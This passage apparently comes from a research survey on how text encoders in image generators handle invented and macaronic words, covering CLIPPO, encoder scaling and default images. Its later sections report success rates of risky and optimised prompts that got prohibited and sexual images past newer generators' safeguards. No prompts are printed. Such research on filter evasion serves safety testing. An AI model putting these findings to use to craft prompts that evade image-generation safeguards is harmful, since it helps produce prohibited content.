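T5 reads in both directions, so a made-up word's content may end up in any of its pieces, as happened with "pelican". Gemma and Qwen read in one direction, like CLIP, but they have no end token trained to summarise the text. Generators built on them usually read the vectors at all positions, and they accept prompts longer than CLIP's 77 tokens. *i1* allows 256 tokens for most of its encoders, and FLUX.1 allows up to 512 for T5.

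These generators may depend on individual words more than one would expect from their encoders. Spingarn and colleagues show that the generators can follow a prompt using something close to a bag of words, in which each word's vector encodes the word's position but little of the sentence's structure. A made-up word would then have to affect the image mainly through its own vectors.

### Reading text as pixels

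*CLIPPO* (Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby, 2022) removes the tokeniser. Its model draws the caption as black-and-white letters on a blank image, cuts the image into square patches and passes them through the same network that processes photographs. Training uses CLIP's contrastive loss on pairs of photographs and drawn captions.

CLIPPO, which has 93 million parameters, labelled 61.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A conventional model with separate encoders and 203 million parameters, trained on the same data, reached 65.1%. In a search test across 36 languages, CLIPPO did about as well as or better than comparable models with 32,000-entry vocabularies, except for one whose tokeniser was built from a large multilingual text collection.

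Reading text as pixels removes the abrupt changes that merges cause. "Heron" and "herom" differ only in the pixels of their last letter, and a Greek capital A looks the same as a Latin one. But the fragments of a macaronic word would still be visible. The letters "oise" look the same at the start of "oiseaux" and inside "uccoisegeljaros", and the image has no token boundaries. Such a model might therefore respond to macaronic words as readily as CLIP does, including those that cut across CLIP's token boundaries. Tschannen and colleagues report results on classification, search and language understanding, but not on invented words.

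### A bigger text encoder for CLIP

Another option is to keep CLIP's training method but enlarge the text encoder. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders, and tested them on 30 tasks without further training. For most image encoders, performance rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell.

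| Text encoder, paired with an image encoder of 86 million parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| 37 million parameters | 38.2% |
| 63 million (the usual size) | 37.7% |
| 145 million | 37.0% |
| 145 million, with stronger weight decay on the text side | 39.3% |

The largest text encoder had the lowest training loss but did worse on new captions, so it was overfitting, meaning it had learned details of the training captions that don't carry over. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, counteracts overfitting. Doubling it for the text encoder alone gave the best result in the table, while increasing it for the image encoder alone made results worse.

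Char and colleagues trained on at most 12 million pairs, a small fraction of what OpenAI used, and warn that the effect could shrink or disappear with more data. They did not test image generation, where *Boogu-Image-0.1* found the opposite trend, with larger Qwen3 encoders producing better images. However, those encoders had been trained on enormous amounts of text before they were connected to a generator.

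Researchers disagree about how much that earlier training helps. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained a family of generators called Halcyon from scratch on 100 million captioned images, without a separate text encoder. A version with 1.6 billion parameters beat a generator that used Qwen3, scoring 35.3 against 41.0 on a measure like FID, where lower is better. Adding text-only training did not improve the pictures. Like CLIP, such a generator learns words only from captions, so word fragments could again pick up visual meaning directly.

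### Made-up words on the newer encoders

No published study seems to have tested macaronic or evocative words on a generator that uses T5, Gemma or Qwen. Fraser tested invented words on a CLIP-based generator. The closest result comes from *Kiki or Bouba?*, which found a link between letters and shapes in the T5-based DeepFloyd but did not test whether invented words affect the subject of an image.

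Less direct evidence is mixed. Because some strings failed in DALL-E mini, Millière suspected that larger models are more susceptible. Newer generators also follow ordinary risky prompts more faithfully. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 79% of these prompts produced prohibited pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 90% with the newer HiDream and 92% with Stable Diffusion 3. The last figure is inflated because the tests included only prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1.

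Strings tuned to an old encoder seem to work less well on a new one, though the drop is uneven. *InGuard* includes two sets of prompts that other researchers had optimised against early versions of Stable Diffusion. On the five newer generators, one set still produced sexual images in 45% to 60% of cases and the other in 1% to 26%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of made-up words, since such prompts can also contain ordinary words that work with any encoder.

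An unfamiliar string can also trigger a "default image", one that looks similar across unrelated prompts. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists altered words such as "tractoajrte" among the prompts that often do this, but the study then set those prompts aside to focus on realistic ones. A test of made-up words on newer generators would have to rule out this effect, because a string can produce consistent images without having any meaning for the model.
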